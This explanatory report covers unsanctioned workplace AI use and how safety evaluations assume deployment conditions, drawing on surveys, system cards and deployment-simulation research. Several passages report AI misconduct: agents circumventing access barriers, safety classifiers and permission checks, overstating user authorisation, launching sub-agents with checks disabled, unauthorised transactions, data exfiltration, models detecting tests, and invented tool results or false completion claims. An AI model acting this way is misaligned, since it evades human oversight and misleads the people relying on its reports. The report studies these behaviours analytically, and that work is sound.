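# Unsanctioned AI use at work and what safety evaluations assume about deployment

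## What counts as unsanctioned AI use at work

Unsanctioned AI use at work means using an AI tool, account or feature for work without the employer's approval. Many sources call it "shadow AI". In a typical case, a consultant has to summarise a long client report before a meeting. The firm provides Microsoft Copilot, but the consultant prefers ChatGPT, pastes the report into a private account and gets a usable summary a minute later. Nobody else at the firm learns of it.

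This obviously matters to the firm, because a client's text now sits with an outside company under the consultant's private terms. Its relevance to AI safety is less obvious. ChatGPT runs on a model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that turns a user's input into an output such as a summary. Before release, the company that trained the model (the developer) runs safety evaluations to find out what harm it might do. Testers give the model a set of tasks and count how often it invents facts, say, or helps with something dangerous. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, known faults and safeguards. They also publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model. The consultant probably complied with the developer's policy but broke the firm's rules.

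Tests and policies both make assumptions about who will use the model, for what, and under whose supervision. They often assume there is a deployer, the organisation under whose authority the system runs. Here the deployer should have been the firm, but the consultant bypassed it.

Unsanctioned AI use is riskier when the software can act. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools to carry out those actions, such as a command line, a browser or the file system. If the consultant's software had searched the shared drive for the report and emailed the summary to the client, it would have been an agent.

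### Tool, account and purpose

"Approval" covers three separate questions: whether the employer has approved the tool, whether it manages the account and so can configure it and keep logs, and whether it has approved the purpose, meaning this kind of task with this kind of data. The consultant's firm has not approved the tool and does not manage the account, but it has quite possibly approved the purpose, because it may allow staff to summarise client reports with Copilot.

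If the firm had instead chosen ChatGPT and the consultant had used the free version at home out of habit, the tool would be approved but the account would not. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the security vendor BlackFog in which about 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved. If the consultant had used the managed account to rank colleagues for redundancy, only the purpose would be unapproved.

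A workable rule is that AI use is sanctioned when the employer has approved the tool and the purpose, and either manages the account or has expressly agreed to a private one. All other use is unsanctioned. It helps to record which condition was not met, because the employer has no logs from a private account but may have complete logs of use for a purpose that nobody assessed.

Published definitions disagree about whether the employer's knowledge matters. The law firm CMS, in *Shadow AI* (2026), groups together use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight". The security company KnowBe4, according to TechRadar's *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*, counts unapproved use whether or not the employer knows about it. Approval is the better test, because employers often know about use they have not approved. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026),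 Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure. One organisation knew from its logs that staff were uploading huge volumes of documents to ChatGPT.

### Shadow IT, tolerated tools and embarrassment

Shadow IT is an older problem than unsanctioned AI use. *Shadow IT*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in 2023, applies the term to unknown assets that people use for business purposes, such as a personal cloud account with company files in it. The agency classed shadow AI as a form of shadow IT in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Both involve well-meaning staff, slow official channels and data in places the employer cannot list. But a security team that finds an unapproved file-sharing service knows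 what it is for, because it does roughly one job, while finding a chatbot reveals little about how staff use it, because the same window can draft a tender, debug code and interpret a contract. The employee also doesn't have to install or connect anything. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues note from earlier studies that data is exposed as soon as it is entered in a prompt, and that the exposure is hard to undo.

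A further difference is that agents leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers (programs that give an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol). Canale and Soulis model how these artefacts accumulate. Each month an organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved artefacts. A share φ of the stock is agentic, and each agentic artefact creates σ new ones a month. The stock levels off if σφ is below δ and grows exponentially if σφ is above δ, regardless of how many people the organisation employs. With their illustrative numbers, raising the retirement rate from 5% to 15% a month replaces exponential growth with a plateau of ten artefacts per employee, still ten times the level for ordinary shadow IT. They know of no measurement of σ, so an organisation cannot use the model to determine which side of the threshold it is on.

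"Bring your own AI" is a looser phrase for any tool that employees supply themselves, and some of it is sanctioned. NCSC makes the same distinction for private phones and laptops. Under a working bring-your-own-device policy, the organisation keeps some control over its data, while with shadow IT it does not know what risk it is running. Use that managers tolerate but have not approved is still unsanctioned. One of the Australian leaders said of private tools, "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Managers there know about the use, but nobody has approved a tool, an account or a task. If staff can apply for an exception and somebody formally accepts the risk, the use is approved, even if the employee pays for the subscription.

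Employees also hide AI use that nobody forbids. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, excluding anyone whose employer prohibited generative AI. Several still concealed their use. One fixed a colleague's Excel formula with AI and let her believe he was a genius. Stigma came up in 69% of the 1,000 general-workforce interviews that Anthropic (2025) ran with an AI interviewer. One fact-checker in that sample tells nobody about their process because of how people feel about AI. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) reanalysed those interviews and 250 more from creative workers and scientists. They counted 822 cases in which people obscured how unsure, attentive or hard-working they had been, or let AI obscure it, and 50 in which they resisted doing so. The coding did not cover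 employer approval, so these numbers measure reticence and are little evidence of rule-breaking.

Some of that reluctance to mention AI is prudent. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations once evaluators could see how many they had taken, even though they knew the evaluators had instructions to consider only expected accuracy. The workers performed worse as a result. Workers acting as evaluators penalised three extra AI recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer. An employee who doesn't mention using AI may therefore be using the tool the employer bought.

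### Hard cases

**A vendor switches on an AI feature inside approved software.** The Australian leaders repeatedly described suppliers activating features themselves, sometimes mentioning them only in small print. The employee is using an approved program through a managed account and did not seek out the feature. But the employer approved the program before it contained a model, and that approval does not cover a function nobody had seen. The use is unsanctioned even though the employee is not to blame, because the definition depends on approval, not fault.

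According to Microsoft's documentation, an employee can open a work document in Word and use Copilot on it through a personal subscription. This is available by default, according to the policy text reproduced in Topedia's *Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents*, but administrators have a setting that blocks it. The employer keeps much more control than it would if the employee used a private chatbot account. Microsoft tells subscribers that file access stays tied to the work account and that the employer can audit what Copilot does. The use is unsanctioned if no administrator has reviewed the setting, because the permission then came from Microsoft and not the employer. An administrator who reviews the setting and leaves access on has agreed to the use of personal subscriptions.

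**An employee uses an approved tool and account for a purpose nobody assessed.** One leader described staff using approved technology on data they were allowed to open, but "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Another described an AI-generated analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Access rules govern which files a person may open. They were written for people who would not read all those files together, but a model can do that in seconds.

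If a firm has no AI policy, it has approved nothing, so all AI use there is unsanctioned, even though nobody has broken a rule. One worker whom Xia and colleagues interviewed kept quiet about using AI because the employer's policies were still in draft, and assumed that everyone else was doing the same. It seems best to count such use as unsanctioned but label it unregulated rather than prohibited. The distinction matters for surveys because this worker would answer yes to "Have you used a tool your employer has not approved?" but no to "Have you broken your employer's AI policy?"

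**Technical permission to install software does not make an AI tool sanctioned.** A tool that an administrator installs without approval is unsanctioned unless the administrator's job includes deciding which AI tools the organisation accepts. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of administrators who deployed tools without seeking approval, and of staff who built their own systems to search internal documents and feed the results to a model. One employer found out about such systems only when the builders wanted to share them.

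**An employee uses a private phone at the desk.** Whether this counts depends on whether the phone is used for work. A question about dinner falls outside the definition. If the employee photographs a spreadsheet on the office screen and asks a private chatbot to explain it, the account is private, and in most firms the tool and the purpose are unapproved too. Leaders in the Australian study gave this workaround as a reason not to rely on blocking.

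### Why employees do it

Employees rarely use unsanctioned AI out of malice. The Australian leaders gave seven reasons for it: pressure to produce, free tools already on everyone's phone, executives whose enthusiasm staff took as permission, poor internal systems (some databases dated from the 1980s), unclear approval rules, little knowledge of AI in the organisation, and planning cycles of four or five years in a field that changes monthly. Employees gave their own reasons in Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*: 41% said they were used to the tool from private life, and 28% said their employer offered no approved option. Microsoft sells such an option, so these figures call for some caution. Supplying an approved tool does not end the practice. Staff at several of the Australian organisations kept using public tools after Copilot arrived.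 CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the NCSC's 2026 post lists among the causes approved tools that do not meet people's needs and policies that are unclear or too strict.

### Routes to a model

An employee can reach the same model in several ways, and the route largely determines what the employer can find out. The table applies to a company laptop with ordinary corporate monitoring.

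| Route | How it works | What the employer can normally see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web chat | The employee types into a site such as ChatGPT in a browser | The visit, if web traffic passes through company controls; a bare record of the visit does not show whose account it was |
| Browser extension | An add-on sends page content to its vendor | The installed extension, if the employer inventories extensions |
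| Desktop agent | An installed program acts on files and applications | The product and often its activity, if the security software recognises it |
| API key | A script calls the developer's service directly, using a secret code that identifies the paying customer | A connection to the service, but from network records alone not which program made it |
| Reseller | A service such as OpenRouter passes requests on to many developers' models | A connection to the reseller, if the employer's catalogue lists it; not which model answered |
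| Model run locally | A program such as Ollama runs a downloadable model on the laptop itself | No outside traffic when the model runs; perhaps the installed program |

Popular products on managed machines are fairly easy to find, but home-made or indirect arrangements are hard to find. Canale and Soulis compared the traces that two agents left on one workstation. The commercial coding agent Claude Code left evidence in all six places they looked, from its installation record to its history folder. A short Python script that behaved the same way left two traces, a network connection and a command line it had opened. Web-monitoring products rely on catalogues of applications. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000, but its product cannot discover an application that isn't listed. With many agents, an employee can also switch from one route to another by changing a single setting.

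Watching behaviour alone does not solve this, because an ordinary automation script also holds a connection open and runs commands. When Canale and Soulis tested two simple behavioural rules, both flagged every harmless script they had built to mimic an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none of these scripts and found all 12 test agents in most runs. The trial used one workstation and synthetic agents, so it gives little idea of the detection rate in a real company. Even in this trial, a single scan caught an agent that ran intermittently only about one time in three, and the detector missed agents running inside a Linux subsystem on the same machine. Unmanaged personal phones were outside its scope.

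## What safety evaluations assume about how a model is used

A safety evaluation makes assumptions about users, tasks, data, tools and supervision, which together form its deployment picture. How much a wrong picture matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon remains valid despite almost any mistake about ordinary users. But such mistakes can make a forecast that the model will invent facts in 300 of every 100,000 responses wrong, because that number is an average over whatever people ask.

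### Capability tests, stress tests and forecasts

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic concluded that this model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That judgement doesn't depend on how many users ask about weapons, since one would be enough. It assumes little about deployment beyond an attacker with a certain level of skill and access. Office workers who use the model without permission hardly change that assumption, unless they give outsiders access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, which Anthropic reserves for vetted people and organisations.

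A stress test uses prompts that are difficult, severe or adversarial. The main safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of hard conversations from real traffic, chosen around cases that existing models handled badly. Its test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets don't represent average traffic. In another OpenAI test, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. This is good evidence that Astra is more restrained, but it doesn't mean that Astra will do this in one in five of an employee's tasks, because every test run involved a barrier.

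A stress test can rank two models without including any typical prompts, but it still depends indirectly on how models are used. If a developer collects hard cases from conversations in which earlier models failed, the collection will not include faults that occur mainly in conversations the developer never examines.

To estimate a model's misbehaviour rate (the number of responses with a given fault per 100,000), a developer needs prompts that match what users will send, both in content and in proportion. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations provide little evidence about such rates. They work at OpenAI, and their criticism covers OpenAI's own published evaluations.

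### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in pre-release tests and how it performs in the real world. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks that do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets the model reach the right answer by a shortcut. A high score can also fail to predict behaviour in use. In one experiment the report describes, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Test designers also cannot foresee every use. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the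 past tense.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from several conventional evaluations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves when an employee uses it at work, even if the task is the same.

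The gap can also arise without any such recognition, simply because the tests come from the wrong population. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in deployment. L is the extra expected harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the number of test inputs, drawn at random. Whatever method an evaluator uses to estimate the risk from the test results, the expected error in the worst case is at least

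(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that the tests contain no trigger. When that happens, a faulty model and a sound one give the same answers, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart.

Suppose triggers make up one test prompt in 100,000 but one prompt in ten at a particular workplace, and a trigger always causes harm (L = 1). With 10,000 random tests, the chance of including no trigger is about 90%, and the guaranteed worst-case error is about 2.3 percentage points, on a true risk that could be as high as 10%. A 95% chance of including at least one trigger would require about 300,000 tests. Srivastava's own example is a self-driving car tested where snow is rare and sold to someone who lives where it snows.

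The bound applies to evaluators who sample blindly from the wrong population. Without cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava can prove only a much weaker bound for evaluators who choose their own test inputs. The guaranteed error scales with ε instead of δ, which makes it negligible in the example. An evaluator who suspects that pasted client contracts cause trouble can test client contracts. The result is therefore mostly an argument for finding out what people do with a model.

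### Deployment simulation, step by step

OpenAI can find out directly because it holds records of past conversations. Williams and colleagues replay the openings of those conversations with a model OpenAI has not yet released. Here, X is the unreleased model and Y is the current one.

1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
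2. Model X writes the next response, and only that one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to the list, fix the instructions for an automated grader for each fault, and count. The share of simulated responses with fault c, written r_c(X → Y), is their forecast of r_c(X), the share after release.
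5. Once X is public, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecasts.

Because the researchers sample messages rather than people, someone who sends 100 messages a day counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one. The method's main attraction is that its predictions can be compared with what happens after release. Stress-test scores can't be checked this way because they don't predict what will happen in ordinary traffic.

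Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All the conversations used the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of fault, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual material or encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine concern the model's conduct. Several of the nine matter to anyone who uses a chatbot for work, including inventing a tool's output, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and presenting as true something the model's own reasoning had indicated was false. No category covers confidential data in a prompt, or a user who has no right to share it.

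The easiest thing to forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard-prompt benchmark on the harmful-content categories that both cover. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the benchmark in 7 (54%), though this is a small sample. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the benchmark in 16.

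Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. A correlation this high is easy to get because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets this ordering roughly right will score highly. GPT-5.4 is the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Using its published rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

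Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates still held. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. This makes sense because the simulation has some error of its own, which outweighs its benefit when rates have barely changed. In one category with a large change, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results 207 times per 100,000 responses, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation had predicted 198.

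The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast implied a drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

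The simulation's error on invented facts was less dramatic than its error on calculator hacking, but it probably matters more to people who use ChatGPT for work. The simulation predicted invented facts in 127 of every 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 322. The forecast was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed 195 responses per 100,000, compared with 34 for calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

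The GPT-5.4 forecasts also warrant some caution. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before release, then improved the pipeline and registered a second set after release but before seeing any outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. They say that its remaining advantage over the hard-prompt benchmark in estimating rates (p = 0.047) should not count as confirmation.

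The method is also of little use for assessing rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. For these rare failures, OpenAI still relies on stress tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail.

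### Whose conversations are in the sample

A forecast made this way holds for the traffic that went into it. Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users do not want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations
- the API, the route for scripts and other companies' software
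- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files, which their processing pipeline could not handle
- OpenAI's own employees

They say themselves that their estimates are most representative of what remains. (For coding agents they ran a separate simulation, using traffic from OpenAI's staff.)

The consultant in the earlier example needs a summary of a client's report. Details that have little to do with this task determine whether the conversation can become part of OpenAI's safety evidence.

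| How the consultant gets the summary | Does the employer manage the account? | Can the conversation enter the sample? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pastes the text into a personal ChatGPT account with data sharing on | No | Yes, if a Thinking model answers |
| Attaches the report to a chat in the same account | No | No |
| Pastes the text with data sharing off, or in a Temporary Chat | No | No |
| Pastes the text into the firm's ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | No |
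| Runs a script with a private API key | No | No |

The sample excludes employees' approved use of ChatGPT Enterprise but can include their unapproved use of personal accounts. The developer can therefore sometimes see use that is hidden from the employer.

But OpenAI usually cannot tell which conversations involve unsanctioned use, because it removes account-linked identifiers before the analysis and a conversation rarely shows whether an employer approved it. A pasted client report looks much the same whether it came from a self-employed consultant, who needs nobody's permission, or from an employee who was breaking a rule. The forecasts therefore cover some unsanctioned use, in an unknown proportion, and OpenAI cannot use them to calculate a separate misbehaviour rate for it.

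Whether work can enter the sample depends on the product and its settings, so employer approval isn't an exact guide to what is included. Approved work can enter if, for example, a small firm tells its staff to use personal accounts, and work an employee does with an unapproved API key is excluded.

Those settings probably skew the sample too. An employee who turns off data sharing before pasting in a client's text protects the client a little, but also keeps that conversation out of the sample. The unsanctioned work that remains probably comes disproportionately from people who never looked at the setting. Excluding attachments may matter even more, because so much office work starts from a document.

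### What a conversation leaves out

Even a complete set of conversations would leave out most of the circumstances around them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for personal advice. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. Health care and finance professionals wrote profiles of hypothetical people with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a person with a given profile.

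For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with all three models and on both subjects. The responses were the same in both conditions, so the entire difference came from what the judge knew about the user. For people of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice hardly changed. For people of low vulnerability, the generic score was, if anything, slightly too strict.

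Testing with prompts in which users disclose more about themselves did not completely close the gap. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered most relevant to safety or by what regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, and some of the gap remained in both versions. Deployment simulation has the same difficulty, because a real prompt contains only what the user chose to type, and the graders have little else to go on.

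The study was exploratory, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge's scores against human raters, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. They also studied personal advice, not office work. In office work the missing circumstances are different, such as whether the client allowed its data to leave the firm, whether a colleague will check a summary, and what happens if a figure in it is wrong. The same summary could be harmless as a reading aid and dangerous as the sole basis for a loan decision. In an approved deployment, the employer could at least tell the developer which use it intends, but it cannot do so for a use it does not know about.

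### System prompts, safeguards and supervision

System cards describe the conditions of each test, which often differ from those a given user will meet. One such condition is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user types anything. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. It reported the same for Claude Opus 5, compared with the API without a system prompt. With Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic found that responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It dealt with this mostly by updating the claude.ai system prompt and left fixing the model itself to future releases. A script that calls Mythos 5 through the API doesn't benefit from that update unless its author supplies similar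 instructions.

Unsanctioned use through plain web chat can match the tested conditions fairly well. An employee on a private claude.ai account gets Anthropic's instructions, while an approved company application built on the API may run on instructions the company wrote.

Some evaluations leave out safeguards that users normally have. OpenAI ran its hard-prompt benchmark on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check the underlying model. It ran its deception tests without the standard developer prompt, which is present in all its own products and is meant to prevent such behaviour. These scores should somewhat understate how well the model behaves in ChatGPT, and be closer to how it behaves in a home-made script that lacks the prompt. But OpenAI left the relevant protections on for its tests concerning users under 18. Anthropic decides for each test whether to evaluate Mythos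 5.1, to measure underlying capabilities, or Fable 5.1, to reproduce what the general public gets, and it states which one it used.

The same safeguard can behave differently depending on how a user accesses the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, while API users got a refusal. Outside evaluators had to decide whether to count such a refusal as a failure or let the older model try. An employee who moves a task from the app to a script that uses the API changes how flagged prompts are handled, perhaps without noticing.

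Supervision matters most with agents. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications, such as email, messaging and sales, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. OpenAI describes the version with the policy as the default for users. The table gives the percentage of these deliberately difficult cases that ended badly.

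| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy more than halved the overall rate. An employee who ran that model in an agent without the policy would have lost most of the protection against unauthorised transactions. GPT-6 Astra depends on the policy much less, and the policy made no real difference to data exfiltration. This is encouraging for unsanctioned use, because employees get the model's better behaviour however they access it, even where nobody has included the instructions.

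The policy also assumes that the user has the authority to approve the action. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a client's file to an outside address, which the firm forbids. If the agent asks for confirmation and sends the file once the employee confirms, it has followed the policy correctly. The employer's rules affect what the agent does only if somebody has put them into the agent's instructions or built them into the systems it uses, and an employer that does not know about the agent has had no chance to put them into its instructions.

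Developers supervise some of this use themselves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors for misalignment whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its external deployment. This monitoring does not depend on an employer's approval, so it should cover unapproved agents running on Astra as well as approved ones. But it targets models that act against their users' intentions, which is a different problem from employees using obedient models to break their firm's rules.

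Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use gives some idea of what supervision can catch. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which the model launched further agents with permission checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The users work at an AI company and know that it is watching for such behaviour, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI likewise does not treat its simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

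## How common unsanctioned use is, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Published estimates of unsanctioned AI use range from about a fifth of workers to nearly four fifths. A safety evaluation that assumes an employer supervises the work is wrong about a modest share of users if the low estimate is right, and about most people who use AI at work if the high one is.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from what researchers count. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and 600 of them used AI for work in the past week. Of those, 270 used a personal account, and 90 of the 270 also used a managed account. A researcher could accurately report that 27% of employees use personal accounts, that 45% of AI users do, or that 30% of AI users use only personal accounts. If the researcher instead asked whether employees had ever tried a tool the firm had not approved, perhaps 400 would say yes, because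 that question covers years rather than a week.

A percentage of firms doesn't show how many employees use AI, because a firm counts once whether it has one user or a thousand. If one employee in 1,000 uses a certain chatbot, and people choose independently, the chance that a firm of 1,000 has at least one user is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Among customers of Netskope, a security company whose software inspects web and cloud traffic, 77% used ChatGPT in the year to October 2025, but in the average organisation only 15% of staff used any AI app in a given month. IBM's figure of one in five, which Canale and Soulis cite, is the share of breached organisations it studied that reported a breach involving shadow AI, not the share of employees who use it.

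### What employees tell surveys

The highest of the well-known figures comes from a study of 31,000 people that Microsoft and LinkedIn published in 2024. Canale and Soulis report that 75% of knowledge workers in the study used generative AI at work, and 78% of those users brought their own tools. That means 59% of all knowledge workers in the study brought their own tools, and some of them surely had permission. The figure also dates from a time when few employers offered AI tools. As late as October 2024, only 25% of AI users at Netskope's customers had managed accounts.

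The largest survey is a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Canale and Soulis give its main results: 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. More people used free public tools (70%) than employer-provided ones (42%), and at least 12% must have used both.

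Canale and Soulis describe the 44% as a share of employees, but the question may have been asked only of the 58% who use AI regularly, since people who don't use AI can't break a policy by using it. If so, about 26% of all employees have broken a rule. If the figure really is 44% of all employees, then most regular users have broken one. Both readings are possible, so the study supports any figure from about a quarter to somewhat under half of employees.

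The 44% also includes people who broke a rule while using the firm's own Copilot, and leaves out everyone whose firm has no policy.

Lenovo asked about a different measure, AI use beyond the oversight of the IT department. Its *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* draws on a survey of 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, carried out in December 2025 and January 2026. About 17% were in the United States, and the rest were in 11 other countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and Germany. More than 70% used AI every week, and up to a third of employees did so beyond IT oversight. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the full range from the same research as one fifth to one third of workers.

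Lenovo's text does not support the headline figure of 70%. In the text, 70% is the share of employees who use AI weekly, including those whose employer supplies and manages the tool. If a fifth to a third of all staff use AI outside IT's oversight and 70% use AI at all, then roughly 29% to 48% of AI users are outside that oversight. The same press release advertises a Lenovo service for securing company devices, which may have influenced the headline.

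"Beyond IT oversight" is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for unsanctioned use. It could include a tool that a department head had the authority to approve and approved without telling IT. It could also miss an employee who uses a fully managed tool for a purpose nobody approved. The restriction to large employers matters too, since a firm with 20 staff may have no IT department.

LexisNexis' *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found a much higher share in March 2026. In its survey of 1,400 professionals, 53% said they used generative AI tools without formal approval. The security company KnowBe4 reported a similar figure, with "more than half" of employees using unapproved tools. LexisNexis sells AI tools for legal work, so it also has an interest in the subject.

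Several things would push this number above Lenovo's. Professionals do the sort of reading and writing that chatbots are good at. "Formal approval" is also a demanding standard, and an employee whose manager said "go ahead, just be careful" would probably answer that they had none. And 28% of respondents said their organisation had no generative AI policy, so any use by them could count here but not in KPMG's question. In the same survey, 55% paid for their own AI tools, and most of those people used them for work.

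Surveys about intentions are even weaker evidence. IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles* (2025) cites a January 2025 survey of 2,850 executives by the employment company G-P, in which 35% of business leaders said they would use AI tools even without authorisation. This figure does not show how many already do so, and some of them may never have needed to, because they are the people who authorise tools.

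### Whether people admit it

The KPMG finding that 61% of people avoided revealing their AI use is weaker evidence that surveys undercount than it appears, because all of those people revealed it to the survey. Someone can hide a chatbot from a manager who might think less of them and still report it in an anonymous questionnaire. The same applies to the Microsoft and LinkedIn study, in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. The interviews with knowledge workers showed that people conceal AI use even where it is allowed. People would presumably answer a questionnaire from their employer's security team much less candidly than one from a university.

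Survey answers can also be wrong because respondents don't know their employer's rules. In the LexisNexis survey, 42% weren't sure whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. People who are unsure may fail to report breaking a rule they have never read, or may report breaking one that doesn't exist.

A little algebra shows how much these errors could matter. Let p be the true share of people who use AI without approval, and q the share who say they do. Let s be the share of actual unsanctioned users who answer yes, and f the share of everybody else who answer yes by mistake. Then

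q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose 44% of workers in a survey report unsanctioned AI use. If three quarters of unsanctioned users admit it and nobody else says yes, the true share is 59%. If 10% of the others also say yes by mistake, the true share is 52%. If 90% of unsanctioned users admit it and 15% of the others say yes by mistake, the true share is 39%, which is lower than the survey result. These admission and error rates are invented, and the real ones will vary between surveys. But the correction can plausibly go in either direction, so not every self-report should be treated as a minimum.

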